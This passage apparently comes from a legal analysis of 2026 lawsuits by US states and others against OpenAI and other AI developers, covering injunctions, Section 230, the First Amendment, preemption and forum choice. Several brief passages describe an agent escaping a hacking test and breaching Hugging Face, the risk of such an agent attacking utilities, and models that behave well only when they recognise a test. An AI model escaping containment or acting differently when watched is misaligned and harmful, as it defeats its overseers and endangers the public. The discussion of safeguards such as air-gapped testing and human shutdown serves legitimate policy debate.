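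OpenAI responded publicly that safety starts with what companies do themselves, and that it would work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The weak point in Florida's argument is that a company can sincerely want limits on the whole industry without agreeing to stop while its competitors continue. The court has issued no reported ruling on the motion.

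### How strong is Florida's request?

Florida needs to show that it is likely to win on just one count, but the order has to fit that count. If the state proves that OpenAI misled parents about safety, a judge can order the company to stop misleading them. Deceptive advertising would be a weak reason to halt the training of a model that the company has not yet advertised.

The unfairness and nuisance counts could support a broader order. Florida, like Montana, still uses the looser test of unfairness, which covers "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous" practices, and a judge might apply those words to reckless testing. But the June complaint is mainly about ChatGPT and its users, and it predates the Hugging Face attack. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the plaintiff until a court decides the claims in the complaint, so OpenAI could object that Florida is seeking relief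 for a case it has not pleaded. Florida could fix that by amending the complaint.

Proof is another difficulty. The Inquirer noted that the complaint draws largely on news articles and public reports. Those are enough to start a lawsuit, but newspaper articles are usually inadmissible hearsay at a contested hearing. The company's own reports on its agents are much more useful, because a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's statements against it.

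OpenAI has also made it less clear whether an order is urgent. Shortly before Florida filed the motion, the company announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards and "alignment improvements". It can argue that there is no emergency. Florida can answer that OpenAI decides when the pause ends, and that an order would be little burden if the company means to wait for better safeguards anyway. I think Florida has the stronger argument, though an order would add little while the company is already doing what the order would require.

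### What other states have demanded

In August 2026, before Florida filed its motion, a coalition of 15 states including Florida sent OpenAI a letter with a narrower demand. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's summary, the states told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the Hugging Face breach until it could show that such tests "can be conducted safely and responsibly". They also told it to preserve its records of the incident and to protect from retaliation employees who report unlawful conduct.

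The letter is not a court order, so OpenAI could ignore its demand about testing without being in contempt. Ignoring the demand about records would be riskier, because courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. It was reasonable to expect one, and seven of the 15 states have now sued OpenAI: Florida, Texas, and five of the eight that filed together on October 14.

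Those eight suits are mainly about ChatGPT's safety and marketing, but according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states' demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A self-improving model is one that helps to build its successor or upgrade itself. The states worry that a flaw could carry over from one version to the next faster than people could catch it.

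On November 12 four nonprofits sought a still broader order, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to freeze development of the most advanced models (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). They rely on the UCL and list self-improvement and the pursuit of superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful. The order would at least apply to the leading American companies alike. But the nonprofits get no presumption of irreparable harm, and they must satisfy the UCL's lost-money rule. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023 by letting a medical association sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

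### Who would approve the guardrails?

Florida's phrase "third-party approved" does not specify who the third party is. If OpenAI chooses and pays the reviewer, it can look for a lenient one. OpenAI will fear that a reviewer chosen by the attorney general would never approve a model. A few outside organizations, such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, already test advanced models, but they do not certify that a model is safe to build.

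Courts have solved the problem of choosing experts before. The 2002 antitrust decree against Microsoft created a committee of three software specialists with access to the company's source code. Microsoft picked one member, the government picked another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft had agreed to the decree's terms, and the committee was there to help, but the decree was meant to last five years and ran until 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to produce adequate technical documentation.

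Choosing a standard is harder than choosing an expert. "Guardrails" could mean training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its actions or isolating the computers it runs on. Unless the judge says how well these measures must work, a reviewer could approve a weak version of any of them. "New model" is also unclear, since OpenAI could call a major upgrade a revision of an old model. OpenAI could therefore object that an order using Florida's wording is too vague, the objection that defeated the FTC in the LabMD case.

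The eight states' condition is harder to meet because nobody knows how to prove that a model is aligned. Testers can show that a model behaved well in 30,000 trials, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. It is also unclear what counts as self-improvement. OpenAI's engineers use its models to write code, so a strict reading would cover a programmer who asks ChatGPT to fix an error in a training script.

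The demand in the Hugging Face letter is nearly circular, because OpenAI would have to show that a kind of testing is safe without doing any of it. A judge could avoid this by regulating how the tests are run. An order might require OpenAI to run hacking tests only on machines with no connection to the internet, keep complete logs, have a person able to shut the test down at any time, and report any escape to the state within 72 hours. An outside engineer could check each requirement. These terms would address what went wrong in July much more directly than a ban on new models, and OpenAI would find it harder to call them vague.

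Florida's clearest requests, which concern ChatGPT's use of "I" and children's data, have the least to do with catastrophe. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT says "I", and in many circumstances federal law already prohibits collecting a ten-year-old's data without a parent's consent. Florida's warnings about power grids support only the request that a judge would find hardest to word as an order.

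### One state's order and models built elsewhere

Because an injunction binds the company itself, a Florida judge with authority over OpenAI can in principle order it to stop doing something in California and fine it if it refuses. OpenAI would have to take the fines seriously because, according to Florida, the company has millions of users in the state.

But a Florida statute mainly protects people in Florida from conduct that reaches them there. In the complaint, the state said it wanted to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", although its final list of requested orders has no such limit. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and training a model there has a weaker connection to Florida than selling a subscription in Highlands County. A judge in another state would not have to enforce a temporary order, because American courts must enforce only final judgments from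 other states. The US Constitution may limit the order further.

The ban on minors is the easiest part to confine to Florida. OpenAI could check the ages of people who connect from the state, though some teenagers would get around this with software that hides their location. The court could likewise forbid OpenAI to offer an unapproved model to Floridians, which would leave the company free to release it in the other 49 states.

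Such an order would not protect Florida from the danger described in the motion. An agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a water utility in Tampa even if no one in Tampa is allowed to use it. To prevent that, the order would have to govern OpenAI's testing everywhere, which is where a Florida court's authority is most doubtful. Georgia had the same problem with the smelters, but it took its case to the US Supreme Court, which could bind a Tennessee company without favouring one state's courts over another's.

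Several states could also impose conflicting conditions. If Florida and the eight October plaintiffs each won an order with its own reviewer, OpenAI would need nine approvals for one model. If each reviewer independently had a 90% chance of approving a safe model, all nine would approve it only 39% of the time. In practice the reviewers would share evidence and often agree, so the real figure would be higher, but the most cautious reviewer would still set the standard for the whole country.

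### Judges as regulators

The best reason for a court to act is that someone has to apply existing law. A judge who finds that OpenAI's testing breaks Florida law cannot refuse to stop it merely because Congress might later write a better rule.

Courts also have some practical advantages. They can make engineers testify under oath, which a legislative committee rarely does well, and they can change an order when the facts change. In Florida, either side can immediately appeal a temporary injunction. Legislators who dislike the result can amend the statute.

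A circuit judge in Highlands County probably knows little about training AI models, but the same is true of most legislators, and a judge can appoint experts. The more serious problem is that a judge hears from only two sides. Nobody in the case represents the nurse in Miami who uses ChatGPT at work, or the company in Texas that would gain if OpenAI had to stop, even though their interests bear on the public interest, which the judge has to assess. A regulator could ask them, and could apply the same rule to Google and Anthropic.

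Florida case law is even stronger on whether judges have the authority to issue such orders. In 2001 an appeals court in Miami rejected a county's nuisance suit that asked a judge to make gun manufacturers adopt safer designs. The court held that judges may not "enact" regulation "in the guise of injunctive relief". Florida trial courts must follow that ruling unless their own appeals court has disagreed with it. Uthmeier can distinguish the case, because state law barred the county from regulating guns, whereas the legislature has authorized him to enforce both the trade-practices act and the nuisance statute. That authority makes an order against a proven unfair practice legitimate. It is much less clear that it lets a judge require a company to get permission before developing a new product, which would amount to a licensing system.

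A court that wants to supervise research would also struggle to keep up with it. The Supreme Court set its sulphur limit eight years after Georgia won. In the meantime, it gave the smelters time to build equipment to capture the fumes, then took more evidence on how well the equipment worked. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April.

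## Defences that cut across the statutes

OpenAI could defeat Florida's suit, and many of the others, by showing that federal law bars the claim, without disputing what its models did. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for other people's content, the First Amendment protects speech, and preemption displaces state law that conflicts with federal law. Companies usually raise these defences in a motion to dismiss, so a win can end a case before discovery begins.

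### Section 230 and the author of an answer

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under Section 230, no court may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The immunity overrides inconsistent state law, so a company can invoke it against a licensing board or an attorney general too.

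Section 230 applies only if someone else supplied the content, and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When ChatGPT answers a user's question, OpenAI seems responsible for at least part of the answer. Reason quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 in Congress, as saying in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. His opinion, given 27 years after the law passed, is not itself law, but the statute's text supports it.

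The companies' best reply is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in its training data and in the user's prompt. Courts have given search engines immunity for the snippets they display, and a chatbot that quotes a defamatory web page is doing something similar. The comparison fails when the model makes something up. Many courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the Pennsylvania case, Character Technologies therefore has a plausible defence for Emilie's profile because, as Dechert notes, a user created the character. It has a poor defence for the invented licence number.

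No reported ruling seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. The nearest cases concern advertisements on Facebook. In March 2026, a federal judge in northern California let claims proceed in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped an advertiser build and polish its ads. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to promote investments, and the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The judge dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen the illegal content, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. Finnegan adds that the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

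The same federal court held in 2024 that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, as Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains. These decisions are consistent if immunity depends on whether the AI sorts other people's words or writes its own, as a chatbot mostly does. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that *Bouck* binds no other court and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

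Character Technologies did not plead Section 230 in *Garcia*, the best-known suit over its chatbots, according to Fortune (2025). Plaintiffs can reasonably take this as a sign that the company's lawyers thought the defence was weak, though the company did not concede that it fails. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230 immunity, but Congress didn't pass it, so a company could still argue that the existing text protects it.

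### Suing over a design or a promise

Plaintiffs can often avoid the question of who wrote the words by suing over a product's design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against Snap by parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash. The parents said that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The court allowed the suit because it treated Snap as the designer of a dangerous product rather than as the publisher of anyone's message. A claim that ChatGPT lacks a working age check is similar because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answers.

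A false promise is also the company's own statement. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, told users it would unmask and ban people who sent harassing messages. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let the family of a boy who had killed himself sue over that broken promise, but dismissed their product-liability claims because those would have made Yolo answer for what other users wrote. A design-defect claim therefore fails when the supposed defect is the presence of other people's speech.

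Two juries accepted claims of these kinds in March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, with $375 million in civil penalties. A day later, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube over features it found addictive. In February, a California judge had tentatively rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence in the state's suit over addictive design (Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)). Courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity at the motion-to-dismiss stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of *Section 230 in an AI World* (2026).

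In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it was full of cryptocurrency scams. Section 230 barred the claims, although the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The ruling is some help to a company that described its service as safe in general terms and then allowed third parties to cause harm, but it helps OpenAI less because the states allege that OpenAI's own model caused the harm.

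Stanford Law School goes too far in calling the legal setup of the two Meta cases "identical" to that of Nippon's suit against OpenAI. It equates ChatGPT's failure to refuse with infinite scrolling. But infinite scrolling works the same way whatever a user is reading, while a refusal depends on what the answer would have said. Nippon's three claims also depend on what ChatGPT told one litigant. Nippon's better answer to Section 230 is that only OpenAI's model wrote the advice.

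Wiretap suits are the least exposed to the Section 230 defence, because Congress provided that the section does not limit the 1986 act that updated the federal Wiretap Act, "or any similar State law", and CIPA is such a law. The defence is most useful against licensing, unfairness and UCL claims over characters and other material that users supplied.

### *Garcia* and the protection of chatbot output

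Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. The rule also covers private lawsuits, because a judge who orders someone to pay damages for speech is using the power of the state. Historic exceptions include fraud and defamation.

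Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after allegedly becoming addicted to a character based on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, their motion relied on a long line of decisions dismissing suits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and on users' right to receive the characters' output.

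In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She found that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed the claims against Alphabet and a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the rest proceed. These included a claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute, in which the plaintiff cited characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist".

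Conway held only that the defendants had not yet convinced her that chatbot output is protected, not that it is unprotected. People have read more into this than she wrote. She never returned to the question, and no court found the company liable. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and ended the case on October 15, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy.

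Conway's doubt has drawn criticism. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that her observation that a chatbot is not a "person" misses the point because Garcia sued companies, which have First Amendment rights. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), calling AI "an integral and pervasive tool for communication."

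The best argument for Conway's position is that the First Amendment protects people who choose to express something, and nobody at Character Technologies chose, or even saw, what the character wrote to the boy. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform's decisions remain its own expression once it hands them to an AI system. But denying a model's output all protection would have consequences that are hard to accept. Florida could forbid ChatGPT to criticize its governor, which would harm readers at least as much as OpenAI.

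The companies will probably win this point eventually, but it may help them less than they hope. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, notes that speech isn't automatically protected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A company can hardly have more freedom to send a message through a model than an employee would have to type it. A novelist whose book disturbs a reader is in a stronger position, because the novelist isn't responding to what that reader has said he plans to do.

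Conway also held that Character.AI is a product where the claims arise from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than from "ideas or expressions" in it. Eric Goldman's blog calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it produces, and adds that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court has since weakened that last objection by upholding, in June 2025, a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify ages. Most chatbots are not pornographic sites, so a court could still reject a broader requirement, but a plaintiff can now describe an age check as an ordinary safety feature with less risk of losing automatically.

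The question has come up again in a pending case in Florida federal court. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss her suit, saying it could not have known what he intended (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that free speech doesn't excuse the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

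### Restricting professional advice

A licensing law restricts advice, which consists of words even when a human gives it. Some appeals courts used to give professionals' speech less protection for this reason, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices. Licensed centres had to mention the state's low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court sided with the centres, but it left states more freedom to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts and to regulate conduct in ways that only incidentally affect speech.

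*Upsolve v. James* applied this to legal advice. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to advise New Yorkers sued over debts. New York lets these defendants answer on a one-page form with checkboxes. The volunteers would have helped them decide which boxes to tick, without charging them or appearing in court. New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice covered even this help, but in 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the ban against them.

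The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that decision in September 2025. It agreed with Upsolve that the ban regulates speech and not just conduct, but held that the ban is not based on content, as Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* explains. The court reasoned that the ban depends on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the advice. The ban therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

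Judge Lewis Kaplan then dismissed the case in March 2026. He found that New York has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation and that its rules are narrowly tailored (Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026)). On March 30 the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision, without ruling on whether it was correct. Upsolve has appealed the dismissal, and no decision on that appeal appears to have been issued.

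One day after turning Upsolve away, the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, used only talk therapy. Colorado forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law restricted Chiles's speech based on viewpoint and that the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny. Formally, the justices reversed the decision against Chiles and sent the case back. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026) reports that the Court ruled the ban unconstitutional, and a law that discriminates by viewpoint almost never survives strict scrutiny.

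Licensing laws can probably survive *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The Supreme Court's syllabus distinguishes Colorado's law from traditional licensing, which has "addressed qualifications, not dictated a professional's point of view". New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice applies whether a volunteer tells a debtor to fight the debt or pay it. But *Upsolve v. James*, Berry and Greenberg's 2026 brief for the Cato Institute, points out that a volunteer may lawfully discuss how to manage a debt but commits a crime by discussing the debt's legal consequences. That looks like a restriction based on subject matter, which normally triggers strict scrutiny even if the law favours no viewpoint.

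Federal courts already disagree. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to treat clients by video in places where she had no licence, lost her challenge in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. If she wins the pending appeal in Washington, the Supreme Court will have good reason to take up the question it declined in *Upsolve*.

*Chiles* also creates a problem for suits that require no proof of harm. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, but the Court replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves "breathing room for protected speech". Not having to prove injury may therefore weaken a licensing board's case against a chatbot's advice, even though it gives the board less to prove. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* criticizes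 the justices for overlooking the many ways governments regulate professionals' speech to protect patients.

### A false licence and a correct answer

These rulings give quite different results for the two offences in a typical licensing law. Pennsylvania can forbid a chatbot to pose as a licensed doctor with little constitutional risk, because neither fraud nor misleading commercial speech is protected. *Chiles* does not help the company much, because it concerned a counsellor who had a licence.

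Character Technologies still has two arguments. The first rests on a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because it punished the lie even if nobody gained or lost anything. Pennsylvania likewise says that it need not show an injury. The state can answer that Emilie offered an assessment on a commercial service, whereas the man in the 2012 case was boasting at a public meeting. The second argument is that Emilie was a fictional character, and a state cannot ban fictional psychiatrists. A judge could avoid that objection with a narrow order that covers licence numbers and answers to sincere questions about credentials but still lets users write medical fiction.

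A ban on tailored advice is much harder to defend. Nippon wants an order to stop OpenAI from practising law anywhere in Illinois. *Upsolve* does not bind the Chicago court, but if the court followed it, it would apply intermediate scrutiny and might find the order justified by the need to protect courts from invented citations and hopeless motions. States have also barred corporations from practising law for about a century.

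OpenAI can argue, as Upsolve's volunteers could not, that the licensing requirement is in effect a complete ban on a source of information. A volunteer can go to law school, but ChatGPT cannot get a licence however good its answers are. Because the ban would cover correct advice too, it would restrict more speech than the state needs to. A judge could instead require a clear notice about the product's limits, or punish filings with invented citations, without restricting accurate answers.

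The First Amendment is therefore strongest as a defence against bans on practising a profession without a licence, and against unfairness or nuisance claims that would control what a chatbot says. An obvious example is Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using first-person language. The defence is much weaker against false advertising claims. It is also much weaker against most wiretap claims, because they concern a company's listening, and against claims over the failure to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because that failure was not speech.

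### Preemption without an AI statute

Congress can displace state law expressly or by implication. Displacement is implied when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or when federal regulation of a field leaves no room for the states. Both kinds of displacement require some federal law.

President Trump tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. In an executive order in December 2025, he directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states with such laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts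 with an existing federal statute.

The order had singled out Colorado's 2024 AI act for criticism, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against it. The legislature soon replaced the act, which gave the department much of what it wanted without a final ruling. This pressure worked because Colorado had a single, new and controversial statute that it could rewrite, whereas the department could not realistically ask Pennsylvania to repeal its Medical Practice Act.

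Tech Brew expects general licensing rules to be harder to displace than laws about AI, and there are good legal reasons to agree. A federal law aimed at state "AI laws" may not cover a statute that never mentions AI. Courts also hesitate to infer that Congress meant to displace state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated, and the Supreme Court upheld state licensing of doctors in 1889. A state's ban on deception is also unlikely to conflict with federal law, because the FTC Act bans deception too. The executive order asked the FTC to explain when that act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, but an attorney general who sues over a false safety claim isn't trying to change a model's truthful outputs.

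Federal law has overridden general statutes before, however. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not use their consumer-protection statutes against misleading advertisements for air fares, because Congress had barred state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". In 2008 it let smokers sue under Maine's general statute over cigarettes advertised as "light". Federal law barred state requirements "based on smoking and health", but the Court decided that a duty not to deceive people was based on neither. The outcomes differed mainly because Congress had worded the two bans differently.

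A federal ban on state rules about how companies design or test AI models could defeat Florida's attempt to halt new models and still leave in place its claim that OpenAI lied to parents. A company would argue that a court order counts as a state rule, which is often correct in a suit under a general statute.

None of the three main federal bills pending in December 2026 would go that far, since all of them would leave stronger state laws in force. The broadest recent attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Even that moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology.

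If Congress creates a regulator, companies will probably argue that a state cannot penalize a model the regulator has allowed. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2009, when it let a patient sue over a drug's inadequate warning even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. The result could be different if Congress gave AI companies an explicit safe harbour, which it might do to win the industry's support.

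The table shows how much each defence threatens the main kinds of claim under current law. Appeals courts have not applied most of these rules to chatbots, so the entries are predictions.

| Claim | Section 230 | First Amendment | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing: falsely claiming a licence | Low if the model wrote the claim; higher if a user did | Low, except for obvious fiction | Low |
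| Licensing: giving tailored advice | Low | High, although *Upsolve* favours the states | Low |
| Wiretap laws | None, because Congress exempted them | Low | Low |
| Consumer protection: deception | Low for the company's own promises | Low, because misleading advertising is unprotected | Low, because the FTC Act has the same aim |
| Consumer protection: unfair design | Moderate if other users' content caused the harm | High if the remedy would dictate what a chatbot says | Low now; higher if Congress regulates design |
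| California's UCL | Depends on the law or practice at issue | Depends on the law or practice at issue | High if federal law covers the same ground, as copyright law did in *Tremblay* |
| Recovery statutes and public nuisance | Low for a failure to warn; moderate for users' content | Low for a failure to warn; high for controls on output | Low now; higher for orders that halt development |

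## How the choice of plaintiff and court changes the outcome

Two AI companies could release equally dangerous chatbots and owe very different amounts because of who sued them and where. If that were the usual result, lawsuits would give companies little reason to make their products safer. Even for the same product, the outcome can depend on the text of the statute, a judge's reading of it, the remedies available, and the politics of the attorney general who decides whether to sue.

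### The same conduct under different laws

Eliza Taylor would probably have had no wiretap claim if she had been a New Yorker phoning a Domino's in New York, because New York, like the federal Wiretap Act, requires the consent of only one party to a call. Judges can also read the same statute differently. Two judges of the same federal court applied California's statute, and one adopted the extension test while the other adopted the capability test. Plaintiffs can often choose the state, and therefore the statute, but courts normally assign judges at random.

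Similar accusations can lead to different remedies in different states. On November 17, 2026, Oregon's attorney general announced a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI for endangering children and lying to parents about safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Oregon's consumer-protection statute allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so if penalties make up the whole sum, the state must be counting at least 81,400 violations. Iowa accuses OpenAI of much the same conduct but does not count each person reached as a separate violation, so one false safety claim might cost OpenAI only $40,000.

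### Why the Tumbler Ridge families sued in California

Most of the bereaved Tumbler Ridge parents would have recovered almost nothing under British Columbia law. According to CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the families' Canadian lawyers explained that a murdered child's estate cannot claim damages from OpenAI there and that relatives usually cannot recover under the province's Family Compensation Act. The act mainly compensates financial loss, and parents rarely depend financially on a 12-year-old.

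A badly injured survivor would do better in British Columbia, because Canadian courts award the full cost of future care. But since 1978 they have capped damages for pain and suffering, and the cap, adjusted for inflation, is now above C$450,000. The lawyers say the largest punitive award in Canadian history is C$1.5 million.

The law professor Christopher Robinette told the same outlet that California limits wrongful-death damages only in medical malpractice cases. Jay Edelson, the families' American lawyer, expects to ask a jury for more than US$1 billion. He also said that suing where the witnesses are would speed up the case. He conceded that even a billion dollars would not make "a big dent" in OpenAI's finances. That amount is about 0.1% of the US$852 billion at which investors valued the company in March. A C$1.5 million award would be roughly a thousandth of US$1 billion.

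The families filed seven suits in April over OpenAI's decision not to call the police. Survivors filed 30 more over the same decision in the first week of September, The New York Times (2026) reported, leaving the company with 37 suits to defend or settle.

OpenAI wants the cases sent to Canada under *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. The doctrine gives little help to plaintiffs seeking higher damages. In 1991 the California Supreme Court told Norwegian and Swedish families to pursue their claims over Californian heart valves in Scandinavia, and held that less favourable law there was no reason to keep the cases. Federal courts take much the same view. Both make an exception where the other country offers no real remedy, and lawyers for the families suing OpenAI describe British Columbia's law on murdered children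 in similar terms. These families can also point out that OpenAI itself made the disputed decision, though OpenAI can answer that the shooting happened in Canada, where the police and most of the medical evidence are.

If the cases stay in California, the judge could still apply British Columbia's limits on damages. The best precedent for the families dates from 1974, when California's highest court refused to apply a Mexican cap of about $2,000 to the death of a Mexican man. The court reasoned that Mexico had no interest in limiting what its own residents could recover from Californian defendants. But that man died in a road accident in California, and British Columbia has a stronger claim to regulate a death in Tumbler Ridge than Mexico had in that case.

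### Florida's case and the fight over removal

Florida wanted a Highlands County jury to hear its suit against OpenAI. On July 2, 2026, OpenAI removed the case from state court to federal court in Fort Pierce, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over.

A company can move a case from state to federal court only if federal courts have jurisdiction over it. They mostly hear disputes between citizens of different states and claims that arise under federal law. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a suit by an attorney general normally does not count as a dispute between citizens of different states. A federal defence, however strong, does not make a claim arise under federal law, so OpenAI could not have moved the case by invoking Section 230 or the First Amendment.

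OpenAI based its removal of the case to federal court on Florida's children's-privacy count, which borrows the parental-consent rule in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). OpenAI argued that no court could decide this count without interpreting COPPA, and that applying the act to "artificial intelligence research services" raised a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida called the removal "preposterous". The state replied that its complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim and that only one of its several legal theories rests on COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). It also asked the court to make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs.

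OpenAI's argument had some basis, because that one count does depend on what a federal rule requires. But in 1986 the US Supreme Court held that a state-law claim did not become federal merely by borrowing a federal standard for drug labels. Congress also lets states sue under COPPA itself in federal court, but Florida had left that claim out. A plaintiff can generally give up a federal claim to stay in state court.

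The federal court sent the case back to state court in September, by which time OpenAI had gained about ten weeks. Mealey's reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law. The court also ruled out "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law covers a subject so fully that courts treat even a state-law claim as federal. Appeals courts usually cannot review an order sending a case back to state court.

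New Mexico also kept its suit against Meta out of federal court, and in August 2026 it won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, on top of the jury's $375 million penalty, according to Tom's Hardware. The case shows what a state may gain by staying in state court, although nobody knows what a federal court would have ordered on the same evidence.

OpenAI is also defending three private suits in Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the attorney general's complaint discusses too. In those suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. State and federal courts may therefore disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product, even when considering the same shooting. The federal judge has to predict how Florida's Supreme Court would rule, and that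 prediction may be wrong.

### Eight courts instead of one

The eight states that sued in October could have sought a joint settlement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that their attorneys general filed separately to put the cases before local juries.

State and federal juries can differ in their voting rules as well as their members. In Montana state court, eight of 12 jurors can decide a civil case, while a federal verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. OpenAI would therefore need five jurors to block a verdict for the state in Montana state court, but only one in federal court.

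The attorneys general also chose the county. Of the eight courts that Bernard and Hendrix list, five are in the county of the state capital. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia filed elsewhere, in Faulkner, Buffalo and Mason Counties. Florida also sued outside its capital, in Highlands County, where the Florida Attorney General says ChatGPT has thousands of users. The same is probably true of most Florida counties, so this justification would have let the state sue almost anywhere in Florida.

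A state court doesn't guarantee a jury, though. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a judge alone decides a government's suit for civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and that ruling covers much of the case California brought in November. Judges also decide on injunctions nearly everywhere. Local jurors may therefore affect how much OpenAI pays, but they are unlikely to decide how it must test its models.

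### Arbitration clauses

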